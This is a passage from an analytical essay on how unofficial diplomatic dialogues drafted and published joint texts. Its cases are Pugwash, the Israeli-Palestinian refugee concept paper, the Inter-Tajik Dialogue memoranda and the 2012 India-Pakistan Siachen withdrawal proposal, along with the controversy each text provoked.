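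Eaton did not stay anonymous for long. He wrote about the first conference in the *New York Herald Tribune* under the headline "Let's Meet the Soviets Half-Way", defended the Soviet Union on national television, and corresponded with its leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The Continuing Committee decided not to publish any documents from the Lac Beauport conference, but Eaton discussed it in a public statement anyway. Sachse observes that the official conference statements, stripped of controversy and personal opinion, were less interesting to newspapers than a millionaire who traded cattle with the Soviets. Newspapers therefore tended to report Eaton's opinions as if they were the scientists' programme.

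The Americans on the committee complained about this from 1957 and lost patience in September 1960. Eaton had told a news agency that "his" next conference would be in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. Rabinowitch, Harrison Brown and Bentley Glass answered with a letter in the *Bulletin*, which Rabinowitch edited. They wrote that Eaton had neither started the conferences nor had any say in their content, and that he could no longer fund them. They explained that the Soviets had offered to host because all the earlier meetings had been in the West.

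There is no sign that Eaton influenced the wording of a statement. He hurt the statements' reception among Americans, but how much is hard to measure because Sachse's evidence comes mainly from press clippings and the letters of scientists worried about their own reputations. Pugwash would have been suspect even without Eaton. Rotblat recalls that anyone in the West who sat down with Soviet scientists to discuss peace risked being called a communist or a dupe.

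About a dozen donors gave $24,000 for the Americans' travel to Austria in 1958, and $10,000 of it came from Eaton. Rabinowitch and his colleagues believed that Eaton's name put off other donors, which would have made Pugwash more dependent on him. The organisers held the July 1959 conference at Baden, near Vienna, without his money or staff, and Rotblat thought it was poorly organised. The next conference, in August, was again at Eaton's lodge.

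### When the committee began to speak for itself

The August 1959 conference dealt with biological and chemical weapons, and its statement appeared in the journal *Nature*. A library record for Thibault, Lwoff and colleagues (1959), *Pugwash International Conference of Scientists*, lists 26 people. They include Pavlichenko, the KGB's observer from 1957, and Patricia Lindop, a young radiobiologist who was helping Royon run the meetings. The list shows who was associated with the text, but not whose expertise supports it.

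Twenty years later Pugwash had changed its practice. After a workshop on disarmament and development in March 1979, its May newsletter printed a statement from the Executive Committee, as the Continuing Committee had been called since 1967 (Pugwash 1979). Pugwash (1987) did the same after a symposium in Poland on European security, and printed the working groups' reports separately. The committee takes responsibility for such a statement, and participants don't have to endorse it.

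It is unclear exactly when or why Pugwash made the change, but the size of the conferences would have been a good reason, since a committee of a dozen is much easier to satisfy. The 1977 anniversary conference in Munich had 223 participants from 47 countries. If each participant independently had a one percent chance of blocking a draft, it would get through about 80 percent of the time with 22 participants (0.99²² ≈ 0.80) but only about 11 percent of the time with 223.

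The participants also changed in the early 1960s, when governments began to send advisers to the conferences. An adviser who was willing to listen to a Soviet physicist might not be allowed to sign a statement with him. Pugwash also promised participants that nobody would attribute their remarks to them, and listing their names under a public statement would have undermined that promise.

The committee still had to agree across the blocs, since from 1962 it had two members each from Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union, and three from elsewhere. In its January newsletter, Pugwash (1979) reported that the committee was divided over how far the organisation should "go public", and that unanimity was not possible, "nor perhaps desirable". Under the new rule, newspapers are also likely to attribute a committee statement to "Pugwash", and a person known to have attended may have to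 explain at home that he or she never approved it.

### Dissent in the footnotes

In June 2010 Pugwash brought together 21 Indians and Pakistanis in Islamabad, among them current and former policymakers, diplomats and intelligence experts. Butcher (2010) describes *Summary of the First Meeting of the Pugwash India-Pakistan Independent Commission* as "the rapporteur's personal report" and adds that the meeting did not try to reach consensus, "as with all Pugwash meetings". Pugwash did seek consensus in 1957, so its practice had changed a great deal by 2010.

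The report also names its writer, Sandra Ionno Butcher. She worked for Pugwash, the convener, and had help from a researcher at VERTIC, a London organisation and one of the meeting's two funders.

The report makes about 40 "interim" recommendations on subjects from terrorism to trade, and records several disagreements in footnotes. The most pointed is in a footnote to a sentence about the public's yearning for peace. Two Indian participants wanted to add that "dialogue can only be meaningful if Pakistan puts a stop to terrorism". The footnote describes this as a comment "to the report", so at least some participants evidently saw a draft and could respond to it. It then says that most of the others considered dialogue urgent. Readers can tell what the objection was, which side raised it and roughly how much support it had, although the footnote ends with the majority's view.

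Another footnote records an objection to a recommendation itself, which was to revive joint anti-terrorism mechanisms, including shared intelligence. Given past experience, some participants saw no need for these and wanted the two countries' courts to cooperate instead. Under a unanimity rule, the recommendation would probably have been dropped or reduced to a vague call for cooperation. Because the statement includes both the recommendation and the objection, a foreign ministry official can see in advance what opponents will say. In one place the disagreement appears in the main text, which says that "both countries (or Pakistan)" may have to pass new laws to strengthen terrorism prosecutions.

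Footnotes don't make the rapporteur neutral. Butcher decided which objections to print, and she usually wrote "some participants" without giving a number. Naming the nationality of the two Indians also made it easier to guess who they were. A footnote can weaken a recommendation too, because an official who dislikes it can point to the experts who disagreed. But officials would probably have found out about the disagreement anyway, and the footnotes let dissenters record their objections without blocking the report. The Singapore Consensus could have used the same method.

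### Paul Doty's group and the 1972 treaty

Paul Doty, an American biochemist, signed the 1957 statement. In the 1960s and 1970s he led the Soviet–American Disarmament Study Group, which issued no public statements. Kubbig (1998) finds in previously neglected records that the Pugwash conferences were important for communication but had clear limits, and links this to the idea of a separate group for the two superpowers. Scientists from 25 countries had attended Pugwash by 1962, while Doty's group could concentrate on questions that only the United States and the Soviet Union could settle.

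Without a text, nobody had to spend the last day arguing about wording. A Soviet participant could admit that an American argument was good without the admission appearing in print, and an American could criticise his own government's weapons without signing a statement alongside Soviet participants. But outsiders had nothing to read, so ideas could reach governments only through the participants, and historians now have to reconstruct the discussions from private papers and memories.

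The main test of influence is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which strictly limited the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's missiles. In conversations in 1964, American scientists told their Soviet colleagues that such defences would not stop a determined attacker and that building them would speed up the arms race. If one country builds 100 interceptors, each able to stop one warhead, its rival can restore the threat by adding 100 warheads, and may well add more in case the interceptors work better than expected. Both countries then spend a great deal and neither is safer. The Americans therefore proposed a treaty.

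Two of the Soviet scientists later helped persuade their government of this view: Lev Artsimovich, who ran the Soviet fusion programme, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Academy of Sciences. Access to officials made Soviet participants suspect in the West, but it also allowed these two to influence their government.

The credit is hard to divide between the two forums. *Communicators in the Cold War* (Kubbig 1996) studies them together, and some of the same people belonged to both. Doty had been at the first Pugwash conference, and Rotblat lists Artsimovich among the Soviet participants in Pugwash. Pugwash introduced many of these scientists to each other, and the smaller group gave some of them a place to continue their discussions in more detail. For both forums, the evidence is about what scientists said to each other and then to officials, and it doesn't involve any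 joint statement.

Historians disagree more about how much the conversations mattered. Matthew Evangelista made the best-known case for influence in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which Kraft and Sachse describe as a landmark study. He argues that forums like Pugwash gave scientists opportunities to influence authoritarian leaders. This makes sense for the Soviet Union, where a few well-placed people could change a policy without persuading a parliament or the public.

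A different explanation is that American experts worked out the case against missile defence at home and their government adopted it as the basis for negotiations, where Soviet officials would have heard it even if no Soviet scientist had ever met an American one. On this view, the unofficial meetings prepared Moscow for an American idea and perhaps saved time. Emanuel Adler's description of Pugwash as a "switchboard", which Kraft and Sachse quote, fits this more modest role.

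The disagreement is partly about what would have happened without the scientists. Moscow might not have proposed strict limits on missile defences, but ordinary bargaining might still have led to a treaty with similar limits. Soviet leaders may also have had their own reasons to want limits, such as the cost of a defence system or the fear that the Americans would build a better one. It is fairly well established that the conversations changed some influential Soviet minds, but much less certain that the treaty depended on those conversations. Kraft and Sachse still call Pugwash's influence on policy a "thorny question".

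## Israeli–Palestinian and Tajik workshops whose participants wrote the text

Herbert Kelman, a Harvard social psychologist, ran private workshops for Israelis and Palestinians from the 1970s on but did not want them to aim for an agreed document. In a section he contributed to Saunders (2000), a companion chapter to Rouhana's *Interactive Conflict Resolution*, he describes the meetings as "direct noncommittal communication". Politically influential people could try out an idea on their adversaries and later drop it, because nobody would hold them to it.

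Kelman also thought that workshops worked mainly through the people who attended them. He credits his own with developing the individuals, ideas and political atmosphere that negotiators need, and does not mention documents. Saunders counts some two dozen workshops over two decades, with 300 to 400 alumni, many of whom later held significant positions. He adds a reason that applies to any such group. A negotiator has to show the people at home that he defended their interests, while a workshop participant is there to absorb the other side's view. Asking participants for an agreed text puts them back in the negotiator's position of having to defend their own side.

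In one of Kelman's workshops in the early 1980s, the Palestinian participants said that any solution required acceptance of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) as their people's legitimate representative. When the facilitators summed up each side's needs, they put this more generally, as a need to choose one's own leaders and have others accept them. The Palestinians objected that the summary left out the PLO. Kelman found the objection useful because it showed the Israelis that these Palestinians belonged to the mainstream of their own society. The Israelis could hear the demand in private and move on, but it would have been a serious obstacle in a text for publication. Israel did not accept the PLO as a negotiating partner until 1993, so the Israeli participants would have had to reject the demand or publicly contradict their government.

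A group that needs consensus can also reach it without answering the dissenters' objections. John Marks, the president of Search for Common Ground, an American organisation, describes a meeting of Arabs, Israelis, Turks and Iranians that his staff convened in Rome in 1991. Some participants proposed a public campaign against torture. An Egyptian general and an Israeli general objected that the region's governments would then oppose everything else the group did. A Kuwaiti whom Iraqi captors had recently tortured replied that he had no interest in a group that couldn't even take a stand on this. Nobody showed that the generals were wrong about the governments, but they gave way. Marks says they did so to protect the rest of the project.

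### Why Kelman and Rouhana turned to papers

The 1993 Oslo accord between Israel and the PLO left the hardest issues, such as settlements, refugees and Jerusalem, for later "final-status" negotiations. Kelman and Nadim Rouhana consulted widely in both communities and decided that an unofficial group could now help most by drafting joint papers on these issues. They formed the Joint Working Group on Israeli–Palestinian Relations, which first met in the spring of 1994.

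This was less of a reversal than it looks. Much of the work in the earlier workshops was to convince each side that the other had people worth negotiating with. After Oslo there were official negotiators, but they had few ideas that both publics might tolerate on the postponed issues. Kelman and Rouhana had also kept one group of participants together for three years from 1990, so they had some reason to think a group could last long enough to write something. They asked for "concept papers" on how an issue might be resolved, which left the terms of an agreement to the governments.

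Kelman describes the drafting procedure in his introduction to *The Future Israeli-Palestinian Relationship* (Ma'oz, Khatib and colleagues, 1999). The group discussed the subject at four plenary meetings in 1996 and 1997 before anyone began drafting. In January 1998 a subcommittee made up of Kelman, the Israeli historian Moshe Ma'oz and the Palestinian political analyst Ghassan Khatib wrote a detailed outline. The full group changed the outline substantially at its next meeting. The subcommittee then revised the text over five more plenary meetings, and Kelman edited the result.

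Kelman calls the three drafters "one member from each of the three parties", so he counted the facilitators as a party to the drafting. He did more than copy-edit the text, but he could not have imposed one, because eight Israelis and Palestinians had to put their names to it.

The discussions stayed confidential, but the members' names were public and included Yossi Katz, a sitting member of the Israeli parliament. Members had to support the "general thrust" of the paper before it was published. Kelman warned readers that signing did not mean agreeing with every word, and that all the members took part as individuals. Members thus committed to more than contributors to the Singapore Consensus do, but to less than an ordinary signature implies. A member could tell critics at home that he had disliked a sentence, and they couldn't check whether that was true.

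Where the difference was too large for this, the group printed both positions. The members agreed that a Palestinian state would consist "in principle" of the West Bank and Gaza. The Palestinian members said its borders had to be those of 4 June 1967, the day before the war in which Israel took the territories. The Israeli members wanted some changes for security and other vital interests, which the two sides would agree on through trade-offs. The group added that the 1967 borders were a basis for the Palestinians' acceptance of the two-state solution. If a later agreement moved the borders without their consent, the Palestinian members could therefore point out that their support had depended on the 1967 borders.

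### The refugee paper

Joseph Alpher and Khalil Shikaki wrote the group's first concept paper, *The Palestinian Refugee Problem and the Right of Return* (1998). Alpher had directed an Israeli centre for strategic studies, and Shikaki worked at a Palestinian research centre in Nablus. The paper concerns the Palestinians who lost their homes in the war of 1948, and their descendants. Kelman describes his rules only for the later paper, so the members may have approved this one differently.

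Alpher and Shikaki first set out each side's traditional position. Palestinians held that Zionist forces had expelled the refugees and that the refugees had a right to go home. Israelis answered that the Arabs had caused the problem by going to war, and that a mass return would threaten the existence of a Jewish state. Each group of members then wrote the compromise it could defend, rather than looking for a single formula. *New Israeli-Palestinian Position Paper on the Refugee Question*, a summary in Article74 Magazine from the Palestinian refugee organisation BADIL, gives some of the details.

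| Issue | Compromise of the Palestinian members | Compromise of the Israeli members |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Israel acknowledges that it is responsible for the refugee problem | Israel shares practical, but not moral, responsibility with the other parties to the war |
| Return to Israel | Israel acknowledges a moral right of return, but only a limited number of refugees use it | Palestinians give up the right, and Israel considers admitting up to "tens of thousands" to reunite families |
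| Return to the Palestinian state | The state's capacity to absorb people decides the number | The two sides reach an understanding on the number, and Israel gives up physical control of entry |
| Compensation | Israel pays individual refugees and also the Palestinian state | Israel pays the state only, in parallel with Arab payments to Jewish refugees |

The two compromises had much in common. Both groups accepted that Israel had a historic role in the events that created the refugee problem and would pay some compensation. Under both, there would be no massive return to Israel, more refugees would go to the Palestinian state, and some would settle permanently in host countries, mainly Jordan. A final settlement would also dismantle the refugee camps and UNRWA, the UN agency that serves the refugees.

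The table could show negotiators where the remaining difficulty was. Both groups expected only a small part of the refugees to return to Israel, so they were much closer on how many people would move than on what Israel would have to admit about 1948. Barak's use of "also" at Camp David had obscured a similar difference. Alpher and Shikaki made the disagreement explicit, so officials could decide whether an apology was worth trading for something else.

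The Israeli and Palestinian members didn't agree on how many refugees there were. UNRWA counted just under 3.5 million, the Palestinians 4.9 million including descendants, and the Israelis somewhat fewer than UNRWA. They also disagreed about the size of the Palestinian state. The Palestinian members argued that a larger state could absorb more people, which strengthened their case for the 1967 borders. The Israeli members refused to link the two and said that this was a matter for government negotiators, not academics. That is a fair reply from people without official authority, but it also applies to almost everything else in the paper.

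In Alpher and Shikaki's summary of the paper, the Palestinian members want Israel to acknowledge an "individual moral right" of return, but Article74 Magazine, relying on a report in the Israeli newspaper *Ha'aretz*, quotes them as demanding recognition of a "collective moral right". The difference matters because a government could plausibly trade a collective right away on behalf of its people, while each refugee might claim an individual one. The members may have used both terms or changed the wording between drafts, or *Ha'aretz* may have made a mistake.

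The *Ha'aretz* report of 9 September 1998 brought the paper to a wider public, and the reaction soon showed the limits of printing the two sides' positions side by side. In Palestine Land Society's *The Mountain to Climb*, a former member of the Palestine National Council, the PLO's parliament, attacked the paper as a deal made "in closed rooms" without the refugees. He wrote that the Palestinians would forfeit their right of return. The Israeli members had proposed this, but the Palestinian members had kept the right as a principle. He knew there were two versions, since he referred to "the Israeli portion", but he treated the Israeli version as the best offer the Palestinians could hope for and dismissed the Palestinian acceptance of a limited return as either an "echo" of the Israelis or a sign of ignorance.

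He also told readers that Alpher had spent over a decade in Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and that Shikaki came from a refugee family, with a father and brother still in a camp in Gaza. Shikaki's background weakens the claim that refugees were absent, but Shikaki had no mandate to speak for other refugees. The criticism of closed meetings is therefore stronger than the reading of the text, because better drafting could have prevented a misunderstanding about who had conceded what but couldn't have given the refugees a say.

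Alpher and Shikaki hoped to contribute to discussion among decision makers, scholars and the public. There is clear evidence that their paper reached the public, but no comparable evidence that a negotiator used it.

The catalogue entry for Alpher and Shikaki's working paper names the two as authors, the other members as participants and Kelman as the writer of an introduction. When a journal published the paper in February 1999, *Concept paper* (Alpher, Ben-Dor and colleagues, 1999) listed twelve people equally as authors, including Kelman and Rouhana. Perhaps the other members had become more willing to share responsibility, or the journal preferred to list everyone. Either way, Kelman and Rouhana, the two organisers, were now authors of a text whose authority depended on Israelis and Palestinians having written it.

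### The Inter-Tajik Dialogue

Tajikistan, a former Soviet republic in Central Asia, fell into civil war in 1992, soon after independence. Estimates of the dead range from 25,000 to 200,000, and about one person in seven fled their home. Harold Saunders, who had written the first American draft at Camp David, had by then led a task force on regional conflicts with Soviet and later Russian colleagues for more than a decade. The task force was part of the Dartmouth Conference, a series of meetings between American and Soviet citizens that began in 1960. In 1993 three Americans and three Russians from the task force started a dialogue between supporters of the Tajik government and of the opposition.

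The organisers approached more than a hundred Tajikistanis to find people willing to talk to the other side and able to listen, according to Conciliation Resources, a British peacebuilding organisation. They mostly chose people from the second or third level of authority, who could explore ideas more freely than the leaders. About a dozen came to the first meeting in March 1993, and Saunders told Rawson (2001) that they "found it difficult to look at each other". They spent much of the first three meetings discussing the origins and conduct of the war. In August one participant said the group really needed to work out how to start negotiations on getting the refugees home.

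The opposition was so scattered that the government would not have known whom to invite, and the next two meetings dealt with this problem. In December 1993 opposition leaders met in Tehran and adopted a common platform, which two dialogue participants signed. The following month the opposition members brought the platform to the dialogue, and the government's supporters questioned them about it for two days. Some of the main points were written down, but there was still no joint memorandum. The government accepted an invitation to UN-mediated talks in February 1994.

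The participants wrote their first joint text at the sixth meeting, in March, a month before the talks opened. The "Memorandum on the Negotiating Process in Tajikistan" recommended that the negotiators set up four working groups, on the return of refugees, political change, disarmament and economic recovery. The delegates would work on these practical problems instead of arguing about who should govern the country. The participants finished the text within one meeting, probably because they only had to agree on how others might discuss the war, not on how to settle it.

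Nobody has identified the person who drafted it. Conciliation Resources credits the participants, and Saunders's account is no more precise. His archive contains a file on the sixth meeting (Saunders, 1994) with a memorandum on the negotiation process and a working summary that looks ahead to the next session. He therefore kept records from which a draft could be prepared, but moderators ordinarily do this, and it doesn't show that he wrote the text.

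Seven more memoranda followed before the peace agreement of June 1997. They went to both negotiating teams, the UN mediator, UN headquarters and the American government. Dialogue groups of this kind usually agree that nobody will discuss the substance in public unless everyone consents. The UN mediators kept the official talks confidential too, because they believed that public positions would make compromise very difficult. A memorandum that went only to officials did not force any delegate to defend a position in public. The first ten memoranda appeared as a book in Moscow only in late 1997, in Tajiki, Russian and English. Saunders (1999), in *The Inter-Tajik Dialogue*, names the book's editors as himself, his Russian co-chair Gennady Chufrin, and Ashurboi Imomov.

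### Did the memoranda affect the talks?

The first memorandum can't have persuaded the government to negotiate, because the government had decided a month earlier, but the meetings themselves might have. Saunders reports that the foreign minister at the time said five meetings of the dialogue had helped to persuade sceptics that negotiation was possible. Slim (2005), in *The Sustained Dialogue Process in Tajikistan*, and Conciliation Resources both quote a high official as saying that after six meetings nobody could credibly argue that negotiation was impossible. But the sixth meeting took place after the government's decision. The official may just have miscounted, but this testimony comes from people looking back at a success.

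Conciliation Resources also mentions sustained diplomatic pressure and the rising cost of the war as reasons to negotiate. The opposition's leaders still needed convincing after the Tehran platform. In an interview with the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, a diplomat recalls travelling to Tehran in March 1994 and winning their consent to direct talks after two days of hard bargaining, with help from the Iranian government. The dialogue may have made his job easier, but it evidently had not secured that consent.

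The best-known trace of the memorandum is in the machinery that carried out the peace agreement. The Commission on National Reconciliation had four sub-commissions, and Conciliation Resources sees in them an echo of the four working groups. The match is good but not perfect:

| Working groups in the 1994 memorandum | Sub-commissions from 1997 |
|---|---|
| Return of refugees | Refugees |
| Political change | Political |
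| Disarmament | Military |
| Economic recovery | Legal |

The three matching subjects, out of four, are weaker evidence that the idea came from the dialogue than the overlap in membership, because almost anyone would list refugees, politics and weapons after a civil war. Four of the commission's 26 members came from the dialogue. One of them chaired a sub-commission and another was vice-chair of a second. They could have brought the idea with them whether or not anyone else had read the memorandum.

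From the summer of 1995, participants in the Tajik dialogue repeatedly recommended a Consultative Forum of the Peoples of Tajikistan, where regions and political groups would discuss what kind of country they wanted. Slim writes that President Rahmonov and the opposition leader Nuri endorsed it in a joint memorandum of their own in 1996. The forum never came into being, but it is probably the clearest case of an idea passing from the dialogue to the leaders, because they are less likely to have thought of it independently than of a sub-commission on refugees.

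Slim also reports that participants who became official delegates believed the dialogue had discussed several ideas before the negotiators did. That order does not show that the dialogue influenced the negotiations. Montville, another contributor to Saunders's chapter, gives an example from Northern Ireland with firmer evidence of influence. At a workshop in Iowa in 1991, politicians from rival parties agreed that the province should have a bill of rights. Three of them then joined the subcommittee on that subject in the official talks, which reached the same conclusion, and one wrote to the organisers that they had used their "Iowa experience" to good effect.

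Most of what is known about the Tajik dialogue comes from people close to it. Saunders moderated it, and Slim worked for an institute that trains people in Saunders's method. The Conciliation Resources account doesn't independently confirm Slim's, since the two share whole sentences, including a cautious one about how hard it is to separate the dialogue's influence from other influences. The most useful outside witness is Gerd Merrem, a UN envoy who mediated the official talks and so had little reason to share the credit. In an unpublished 1999 paper, which Slim quotes, he wrote that the dialogue had "clearly facilitated compromise at the negotiation table". But he was praising the conversations, which taught participants to look beyond what divided them, and he doesn't mention a memorandum in the quoted passage.

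In May 1996 the participants warned in a memorandum that the main obstacle to peace was the lack of an understanding on how to share power. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP 2023) concludes that the failure to secure fair power-sharing later undermined the peace, and that the government treated the agreement as a short-term concession. It also finds that unofficial dialogue played an expanded role in reaching the agreement but did not last long after the war. So the participants seem to have been right about power-sharing, and the government ignored them once it no longer needed to compromise.

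### Speed and ownership

The Tajik group produced its first text a year after it first met. The Joint Working Group took about four years to publish the refugee paper, and nearly two more to turn an outline on the future relationship into a finished text. The Tajiks were trying to end a war and had a date for the talks. They also wrote for a few officials, while the Israelis and Palestinians also wrote for newspapers and critics, on a question where one adjective could ruin a career. Working slowly gave the Joint Working Group's members many chances to change the text, but the Tajik group got its text to the negotiators before they had organised their work.

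Readers of the refugee paper know that an Israeli and a Palestinian wrote it, and in the disputed passages they can see which group held which view. The Tajik memoranda are written in the name of "participants" in general. This may have protected people whose side was at war with their co-authors, but outsiders can't tell whether a proposal came from the government's supporters, the opposition or a moderator.

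### The moderators' influence

Moderators have less influence when the participants write the text, but they still frame the question. In *The Problem-Solving Workshop*, Kelman and Cohen (1976) include offering theory and commenting on the content of the discussion among the facilitators' tasks. Slim concedes that the early stages of Saunders's method are "heavily driven by the moderators", and that critics fairly accuse such dialogues of working only with the converted. She describes the Tajik dialogue as "outsider-controlled" until its members founded their own organisation in 2000, by which time they had written at least ten of the memoranda.

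The vocabulary of the joint memoranda also suggests Saunders's influence. He argues throughout his chapter for a "multilevel peace process", in which citizens work alongside officials, and one of the memoranda is about such a process. The Tajiks probably borrowed the phrase from Saunders, who chaired half their meetings, though he may have learned the idea partly from them. The aim of the memoranda also matches the question in the first grant proposals, which was whether a group from inside the war could design a peace process for its country.

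The moderators' role can reasonably be defended. A Tajik participant said that the group should work on starting negotiations, and the moderators let the agenda follow. The Joint Working Group rewrote much of the outline that Kelman had helped to draft. Participants willing to object to a summary that leaves out the PLO are not easy to lead. Moderators can also keep a group from spending years on grievances, as might have happened in the first Tajik meetings without a structure.

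The defence works better for the wording of the paper than for the question it addressed. For each issue, the Joint Working Group asked how it must be resolved if the final agreement was to support a stable peace and a cooperative relationship between two peoples. Members could disagree about borders and responsibility when answering that question, and they did so in print. But the question favours answers that both governments could accept, and a large return of refugees to Israel was never likely to be one of them. The critic in *The Mountain to Climb* started from what the refugees were owed, and the members could not have answered that by redrafting their paper.

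## The Siachen proposal of 2012: participants accused of treason

In the autumn of 2012, retired Indian officers accused a group of other retired Indian officers and diplomats of treason. The group had worked out with Pakistani counterparts how both armies could leave the Siachen glacier. The charge was worse than a Palestinian critic's complaint about the 1998 refugee paper, that its writers had made a deal in closed rooms. None of the participants in the Siachen plan could commit a government, and apparently none had signed anything. But the group had published the plan with a list of everyone who took part, and its wording made it easy to mistake for an agreement between the two countries.

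### The glacier and the group

Siachen is a glacier in the Karakoram mountains, north of NJ 9842, the map point where the agreed line between Indian and Pakistani troops ends. Indian troops occupied the glacier in April 1984, and they hold most of the commanding posts on the nearby Saltoro Ridge. Harsh weather has killed more people there than fighting has, according to The Express Tribune's *No headway*. In April 2012, an avalanche killed about 140 people on the Pakistani side. CASI, a centre for the study of India at the University of Pennsylvania, estimates that holding the glacier costs India $180 million to $220 million a year.

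India wants Pakistan to authenticate both armies' positions before either withdraws. Pakistan has feared that this would mean accepting the Indian occupation. A. G. Noorani, an Indian lawyer, describes in Dawn's *Siachen* (2013) how officials nearly settled the matter in 1992. They finished a text at about ten one evening and planned to sign it at ten the next morning, but the Indian negotiator received instructions overnight to wait, and they never signed it. Another round of official talks in June 2012 ended without progress.

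The unofficial group had been meeting since November 2011. The University of Ottawa and the South Asia Center of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, convened it. Peter Jones, the university's contact, had also facilitated the talks in which Iranians explained what they meant by respect. The United States Institute of Peace and a centre at the American National Defense University sponsored the group, with some support from Stanford University.

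The group's final report, published as the Atlantic Council's *India-Pakistan Military CBMs project*, covers confidence-building measures (CBMs) such as military hotlines. It lists full meetings in Dubai, Bangkok and Lahore, the last from 23 to 25 September 2012, and smaller working groups in Chiang Mai and Palo Alto. It also names all 21 participants, 11 Indians and 10 Pakistanis, most of them retired officers and diplomats. The co-chairs were General Jehangir Karamat, a former head of Pakistan's army, and Air Chief Marshal Shashi Tyagi, a former head of India's air force.

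### A plan for how to leave

The Atlantic Council's *Siachen Proposal* is about a page long, with two annexes. The group wrote that both sides "should agree to withdraw from the conflict area", and that each could take punitive action if the other broke its commitments. The two armies would jointly record their present positions and exchange the records. They would agree on where to move their troops. They would also remove munitions and waste, and monitor the empty zone together. A joint commission would draw the missing line beyond NJ 9842.

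The first annex divides the withdrawal into six phases, all in the summer months. The armies would begin by removing medium artillery and finish by dismantling the base camps or converting them to scientific or civil use. Under the second annex, an Indian and a Pakistani helicopter would fly together along the front and photograph the abandoned posts.

Vice Admiral A. K. Singh, one of the Indian participants, explained the bargain in a newspaper article that the Atlantic Council republished. The Pakistani members worried that India would stop negotiating once they had authenticated its positions. The group therefore put the record and the withdrawal into a single package, so that neither side would get what it wanted unless the other did too. The drafters also avoided the contested word "authenticate" and wrote that the positions would be "jointly recorded". Singh thought this covered the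 official Indian stand. A Pakistani member could tell people at home that recording a position concedes less than authenticating it.

Nobody has said who drafted the proposal. It looks as if someone put it together from several texts. The spelling alternates between "demilitarisation" and "demilitarization", and the first annex refers to a third annex on monitoring that does not exist, probably because someone cut or renumbered an earlier version. In *Siachen News & Discussion*, a thread on the Indian military forum Bharat Rakshak, one user suggested that the proposal was modelled on a 2007 paper that Gurmeet Kanwal, one of the Indian participants, wrote with a retired Pakistani brigadier. The user claimed that the two texts matched "to the last letter". This is probably an exaggeration, but Kanwal was an obvious person to supply a first draft because he had already published a detailed plan.

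### How the proposal turned into an agreement

The participants recorded some disagreements in the final report. For example, they reported "no consensus" on how large a military exercise must be before one country has to notify the other. On Siachen they wrote only that the project had "developed a proposal" and that the proposal was attached.

The description grew stronger as other people repeated it. The Atlantic Council (2012) issued a press release on 2 October. Two weeks later, participants spoke at a seminar that serving army officers attended. *Military to Military CBMs and Siachi Track II Efforts*, from the Centre for Land Warfare Studies, an Indian military think tank, summarises the seminar. Many of the critics wrote for the Indian Defence Review, a military magazine, and one of its later articles gave the strongest version of the description.

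| Date | Text | What it says about Siachen |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September 2012 | Final report | The project "developed a proposal" |
| 25 September 2012 | Siachen proposal | "a suggestion achieved consensus" |
| 2 October 2012 | Conveners' press release | The participants "have agreed on a proposal" |
| 15 October 2012 | Summary of a participant's talk | The two sides "have reached an agreement" on resolving the dispute |
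| Later, undated | Indian Defence Review | "the agreement to withdraw was signed" |

The press release is accurate, because people can agree on a proposal without agreeing to carry it out. But a hurried reader could easily miss the distinction, because the first three sentences contain "reached a consensus", "agreed on a proposal" and "adopted by consensus". A day later the University of Ottawa published its own version, *India–Pakistan experts agree on confidence-building measures at Lahore meeting* (2012). Anyone who read only the headline would not have known that the experts had agreed on a recommendation.

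The fourth row matters because its source, Lieutenant General B. S. Pawar, was a member of the group. According to the summary, he told the seminar that the two sides had agreed on both Siachen and Sir Creek, a disputed coastal boundary. But in its final report the group describes "significant disagreement" over where the Sir Creek boundary should run, so either Pawar or the person taking notes exaggerated.

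Tyagi later defended the group in an email, which S. G. Vombatkere, a retired Indian general who opposed the plan, quoted in the Indian Defence Review. Tyagi wrote that the group had worked out a way to demilitarise the glacier "should the two sides ever agree to demilitarize", which describes a method for governments that have already decided to leave. The published proposal has similar wording, but it recommends leaving, since it says that "both sides should agree to withdraw".

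Singh's article suggests that Tyagi was describing what at least some members had intended. Singh divided the problem into why India should withdraw, when, and how, and wrote that the group had settled only how. He listed strong objections to withdrawing: India held the high ground, could stay there indefinitely, and might never recapture the ridge if Pakistan took it. Ajai Shukla, a journalist and retired colonel in the Indian group, had gone further a few months before Lahore, dismissing demilitarisation as a sop to Pakistan (Shukla, *Facts on the frozen ground*). Either the meetings changed his mind or he felt he could help with the method without supporting the withdrawal. Readers of the proposal could not tell that a member might hold the second position, because the group had left out the distinction between how to withdraw and why India should.

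The group and its conveners also left out of all three documents any disclaimer that the participants spoke only for themselves and could not bind their governments. Joint texts often include one, and nobody would have had to concede anything to add it here.

A disclaimer and a conditional clause would have made it harder to claim that the group had given territory away. They would not have satisfied the critics who thought that no Indian should discuss leaving Siachen at all.

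### Who chose the publicity

The conveners published the final report, including the list of names, after the participants had adopted it at Lahore and agreed to make it public "in the hopes that it will stimulate further discussion". It is unclear whether the participants also approved the press release.

The release gave the co-chairs' personal email addresses for further information and no contact at either convening organisation. The university added Jones's address the next day. Naming the co-chairs showed that the plan belonged to Indians and Pakistanis, not to the Canadians and Americans who had organised the meetings. It also left two retired officers to answer the critics. M. G. Devasahayam, a retired civil servant, sent Tyagi a list of 12 questions, the first of which was who had appointed the team. (Tyagi's address was probably easy for him to find anyway.)

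The plan had already reached the press when the conveners released it. Bhattacharya (2012), in *Track II finds a path to Siachen solution*, quoted it in an Indian newspaper on 1 October, a day before the release, without saying who had given it to him.

### The accusation of treason

The most persistent critic was Prakash Katoch, a retired lieutenant general who had commanded the Siachen brigade. He argued that agreeing to withdraw from Indian territory was treason and violated the constitution and a 1994 parliamentary resolution declaring all of Jammu and Kashmir part of India. Karan Kharab, in the Indian Defence Review's *‘Siachen Track II Forum’ on a Treacherous Trek*, called the plan a conspiracy. The politician Subramanian Swamy urged the prime minister to reject "such an abject surrender". Jain (2012), in *Is Congress slyly selling out on Siachen?*, suspected the governing party of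 a secret deal and wanted the government to crack down on "private initiatives".

Katoch met Tyagi during a break at a seminar on 2 November and described their conversation in the Indian Defence Review's *Discussion on Siachen De-militarization with Air Chief Marshal Tyagi, Co-chair Track-II* (2012). Tyagi told him that "no one affixed their signatures" and that the text was an account of the discussion, not an agreement. Katoch replied that the document itself referred to agreement. Tyagi insisted there was none and said the participants had acted as individuals over whom he had no control.

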